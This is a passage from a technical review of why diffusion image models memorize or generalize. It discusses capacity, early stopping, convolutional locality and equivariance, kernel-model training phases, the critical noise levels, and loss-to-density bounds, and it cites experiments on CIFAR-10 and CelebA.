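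The paper also constructs networks that approximate each score to a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$. The network for the empirical score has a number of parameters proportional to $n$, up to logarithmic factors. The size of the network for the true score does not depend on $n$ but grows like $\varepsilon^{-d/(2\beta)}$, where $\beta$ is roughly the number of bounded derivatives of the density.

These sizes are sufficient, but the paper does not prove that smaller networks fail, so the comparison only suggests that memorizing takes a larger network. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=2$, the second formula gives $10^{768}$. It drops below $n=50{,}000$ only if the density has more than about 300 bounded derivatives. The true score of real images may have a compact representation for reasons this theorem does not cover.

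Buchanan and colleagues drew data from a mixture of $K$ Gaussians and trained a model that is the denoiser of a mixture with $M$ components. With $M=K$, the model can represent the true distribution, and with $M=n$, it can store every sample. For $M$ in between, they hypothesized that gradient descent memorizes exactly when a denoiser that stores $M$ of the samples has a lower training loss than the true denoiser. They calculated the model size at which the two losses are equal, and in their experiments memorization began very close to that size.

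*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports the same trend in photographs, using U-Nets (convolutional networks that process an image at several resolutions) trained on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of churches. The smaller networks stopped memorizing at smaller training set sizes than the larger ones did.

Shrinking a network after training has helped less. In *Provable Separations*, a diffusion model trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images copied training images in 73.8 percent of its output. Removing the fifth of its attention heads that contributed least at low noise, then training it further, lowered the figure to 68.6 percent. Removing a random fifth lowered it to 66.9 percent but produced worse images by the usual measure of quality.

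Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because a network large enough to memorize its training set often generates new images before it does so.

### Early stopping

Bonnaire and colleagues measured when diffusion models begin to copy their training images. They trained U-Nets with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of faces from the CelebA collection, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and recorded their quality and the share the network had memorized.

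Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Memorization began after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,000 images that is 300,000 steps, which leaves a window of 200,000 steps in which the model generates good new faces. With 10,000 images the window is 2.9 million steps. At these rates, a model trained on fewer than about 330 images would start copying them before it generated good faces.

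Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time to memorization was still proportional to $n$ when they used the entire training set at every step. After a given number of steps, all networks had then seen each of their images equally often, so a larger set does not take longer to memorize merely because the network sees each image less often.

They attribute the delay to the shape of the empirical score, which has a smooth part close to the true score and a sharply varying part that depends on the individual samples. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. For Gaussian data and a two-layer network with a fixed first layer, they derive the two time scales mathematically.

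Both times were inversely proportional to network width in models with 1 to 16 million parameters, so in wider networks the window lasted fewer training steps but did not close. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) also reports that the window shrinks as networks get larger. A network of width 4,096 had memorized more than 95 percent of the data points after 4,000 epochs, while one of width 256 had barely reached 10 percent after 100,000.

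Bonnaire and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent in their main experiments. When they trained on synthetic data with Adam, the optimizer used for most diffusion models, they found the same two time scales but reached each in far fewer steps. The figure of 300 steps per image is therefore specific to their setting.

Sterling, Bugallo and Tirer (2026), in *Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics*, point out that it is hard to know in practice when to stop, especially if the held-out data are not representative. They instead change the noising process by giving each data point a velocity and an acceleration and adding noise only to the acceleration. On CelebA and CIFAR-10, this delayed and reduced memorization at similar image quality.

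### Architectural bias

Early stopping explains why a network does not reach the empirical denoiser, but not why the function it learns instead is good, since many smooth functions would produce blurred averages of training images.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested how much the learned function depends on the particular samples. They trained two denoisers on disjoint sets of $N$ CelebA faces each, then generated an image from each denoiser using the same starting noise. For $N$ up to 100, each network returned a near copy of one of its own training images. At $N=1{,}000$, the generated images resembled training images with distortions. At $N=100{,}000$, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which resembled no image in either training set.

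At that size, training and test error also agreed at every noise level. The agreement between two separately trained networks is stronger evidence against memorization, because copying would have made their outputs different. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) applies this idea by measuring how much information a generated image carries about the model's training set, which is little when the model generalizes.

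For images, 100,000 samples can be enough only if the network restricts which functions training can produce. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their denoising networks split an image into wave-like patterns that follow its contours, keep the patterns that stand out from the noise and shrink the rest. This method is known to be close to optimal for artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth edges, and the networks' errors on those images were close to optimal too. A different method is best for images from low-dimensional families, but the networks still used some of the wave-like patterns on them and did worse than the best method would.

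Kamb and Ganguli went further and predicted individual images. They derived the best denoiser that obeys two restrictions imposed by convolutional networks, equivariance and locality. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way, and locality means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it.

With equivariance alone, the formula for $D_n$ stays the same, but the list of samples now includes every shifted copy of every training image, so the generator can return only shifted training images. Locality changes more, because each pixel gets its own weights, based on comparing the patch around it with patches of the training images. Different parts of a picture can therefore move towards different training images.

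Suppose the training set contains two images of two pixels each, $(-1,-1)$ and $(+1,+1)$. The empirical denoiser can generate only these two. If a formula instead denoises each pixel using that pixel alone, each ends at $-1$ or $+1$ independently, as in the two-sample example, so the generator also produces $(-1,+1)$ and $(+1,-1)$. With 100 such pixels, two training images yield $2^{100}$ different outputs. If the formula uses a larger patch around each pixel, the patches overlap, so neighbouring pixels must be consistent and the output is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

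The theory's only adjustable quantity is the patch size at each noise level, which Kamb and Ganguli calibrated to the trained networks. Given the same starting noise, the theory predicted the outputs of convolutional networks with a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96 on four data sets (an $r^2$ of 1 would be a perfect match). It also reproduces a common fault of image generators, the wrong number of limbs, because late in generation the patches are too small to coordinate distant parts of a body.

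For networks with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, the median $r^2$ on CIFAR-10 was about 0.77, so the theory is less complete for the architectures now commonly used. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) accepts the close match for convolutional networks and starts from the mechanism to develop a more general theory.

Architecture and training time are compatible explanations. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that architecture alone cannot account for the transition between memorization and generalization, because the same network memorizes a small training set and generalizes from a large one. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' results on face images fit this argument. The architecture helps determine the smooth solution, and training time explains when the network departs from it.

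### Zero training loss without copies

Fitting the training objective also does not always coincide with copying the samples. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that is flexible enough to represent the empirical denoiser but simple enough to follow mathematically throughout training. The model is a kernel method, which approximates a very wide network whose weights barely move from their starting values. The number of samples $n$ grows in proportion to the dimension $d$, and a separate model handles each noise level.

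Training has three phases. In the first, which takes time of order $d$, the model learns the covariance of the data, starting with the directions of greatest variance. Its error on new data is lowest during this phase. If training continues, the model gradually forgets the covariance.

In the second phase, which covers times that are higher powers of $d$, the model drives the training loss toward zero by forming narrow bumps around the training samples. Away from these samples, it treats its entire input as noise, so its estimate of any new clean image is the mean of the data. The model approaches the empirical denoiser and memorizes the training set only in the third phase, after a time longer than any power of $d$.

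The analysis gives exact limits for the error on new data. If the data have mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate and the noisy input is $\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,x+\sigma z$, the mean squared error per coordinate in predicting $z$ is $(1-\sigma^2)/\sigma^2$ in the second phase and twice that for the empirical denoiser. The error doubles because guessing the mean leaves out only the new image, whereas guessing a training image also adds an unrelated image of the same size. For Gaussian data, the best possible error is $1-\sigma^2$.

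| Noise share $\sigma^2$ | Best possible error | Zero training loss, second phase | Empirical denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 9 | 18 |

Always predicting $z=0$ would give an error of 1. So overfitting does little harm at high noise, but at low noise it is much worse than always predicting zero. The supervised image networks, by contrast, could reach zero training error and still perform well on new data.

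Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues also prove a result about what the model generates if training stops during the first phase or at the beginning of overfitting. In high dimensions, a path from noise to image almost never comes near the bumps, so they do not affect the output. The output is approximately Gaussian, with a covariance that depends on the data and the training schedule. It contains no copies of training images, but it also lacks every feature of $P$ beyond the mean and covariance.

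Real diffusion models generate faces rather than Gaussian noise with the covariance of faces, so the kernel model omits something essential, such as convolution or feature learning. However, the paper cites experiments that support the distinction between overfitting and memorization, in which models overfitted their objective but still generated new samples.

### The noise levels that matter

Dodson and colleagues found that memorization in trained networks happens at medium noise. The two-sample example suggests it would happen at low noise, because the empirical denoiser is worst there.

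Of the images generated by a network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 92.2 percent were memorized from the training set, compared with none for a network trained on all 50,000. One network was then used to generate images, with the other replacing it for part of the range of noise levels. The full range ran from 80 down to 0.002. The table gives the share of memorized images among 256 generated this way.

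| Noise levels at which the other network took over | Mainly the 1,000-image network | Mainly the 50,000-image network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 percent | 0 percent |
| Above 8.4 | 93.0 percent | 0 percent |
| 0.14 to 8.4 | 0 percent | 92.2 percent |
| Below 0.14 | 91.0 percent | 0 percent |

Only the middle range of noise levels made a difference. At high noise, many training images have similar weights, and even the empirical denoiser returns a blurred average. The small training set therefore does little harm at that level, as in the first row of the two-sample table.

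At low noise, the empirical denoiser for the 1,000 images returns the nearest one almost every time, but the trained network does not do this on new images. Its low-noise training inputs all lie very close to the training images, while a new image with a little noise added lies far from all of them. The network therefore has to extrapolate, and in practice it removes the noise without replacing the image. When Dodson and colleagues added noise to test images and denoised them in one step, the network trained on 1,000 images almost never returned a training image at very low noise. The share of outputs that were training images peaked at about 26 percent, at noise levels between 1.1 and 5.3.

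At medium noise, both conditions for copying hold. The noisy training images spread far enough to cover the region where new noisy images fall, and a single training image can already have most of the weight. By the time the noise is low, the path is close to a training image, and any competent denoiser will take it the rest of the way. This is why replacing the network at noise levels below 0.14 changed so little. Dodson and colleagues used this finding to reduce memorization by training the network less at medium noise, and they report that image quality did not decline.

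### What a low loss implies about the density

The true denoiser does not minimize the training loss. *Provable Separations* shows that, when the loss is expressed in terms of the score, the true score's excess over the minimum is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_n^\sigma}\,\|\nabla\log p_n^\sigma(y)-\nabla\log p_\sigma(y)\|^2,$$

where $p_n^\sigma$ is the density of the blurred samples $P_n^\sigma$. For well-separated mixtures and any number of samples up to an exponential in $d$, this gap is at least of order $d/\sigma^2$ at low noise. In the two-sample example with $\sigma=0.2$ it is about 24, close to $1/\sigma^2=25$. So a network that brings its training loss down to the minimum has moved away from the true score.

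The density error can be large even when the denoising error on the samples is tiny. In the same example, the KL divergence of the blurred normal distribution from the blurred samples rises from 0.011 at $\sigma=1$ to 3.7 at $\sigma=0.2$, where the empirical denoiser's error on the samples is one in a million. As $\sigma$ tends to zero, the divergence tends to infinity and the total variation distance tends to 1, which are their values for the unblurred $P$ and $P_n$.

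A denoising loss can support a statement about the density if the average is over $P$. Kadkhodaie and colleagues give the bound

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta)\le\int_0^\infty\bigl(\mathrm{MSE}(D,\sigma)-\mathrm{MSE}(D^*,\sigma)\bigr)\,\sigma^{-3}\,d\sigma,$$

where $p_\theta$ is the density that the model generates and MSE is the mean squared denoising error on new data. The factor $\sigma^{-3}$ makes an excess error at $\sigma=0.1$ count 1,000 times as much as the same excess at $\sigma=1$. Low noise, which mattered little for copying, therefore matters most for this guarantee.

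We can estimate the first error in the bound from held-out images. The second is the smallest error any denoiser could achieve, and nobody knows it for photographs. We can therefore compare two models but can't tell how far the better one is from $P$, just as with held-out likelihoods, where the entropy is unknown.

The agreement between networks trained on separate sets of faces shows that the learned density hardly depends on which samples the network received. It doesn't show that the density is correct, because two networks with the same architecture could share the same error. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore define generalization as this independence from the samples, and they test for shared errors on artificial images whose best denoiser they know. The absence of copies doesn't show that a density is correct either, since the kernel model generates new samples from a Gaussian distribution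 even when $P$ has several separate clusters.
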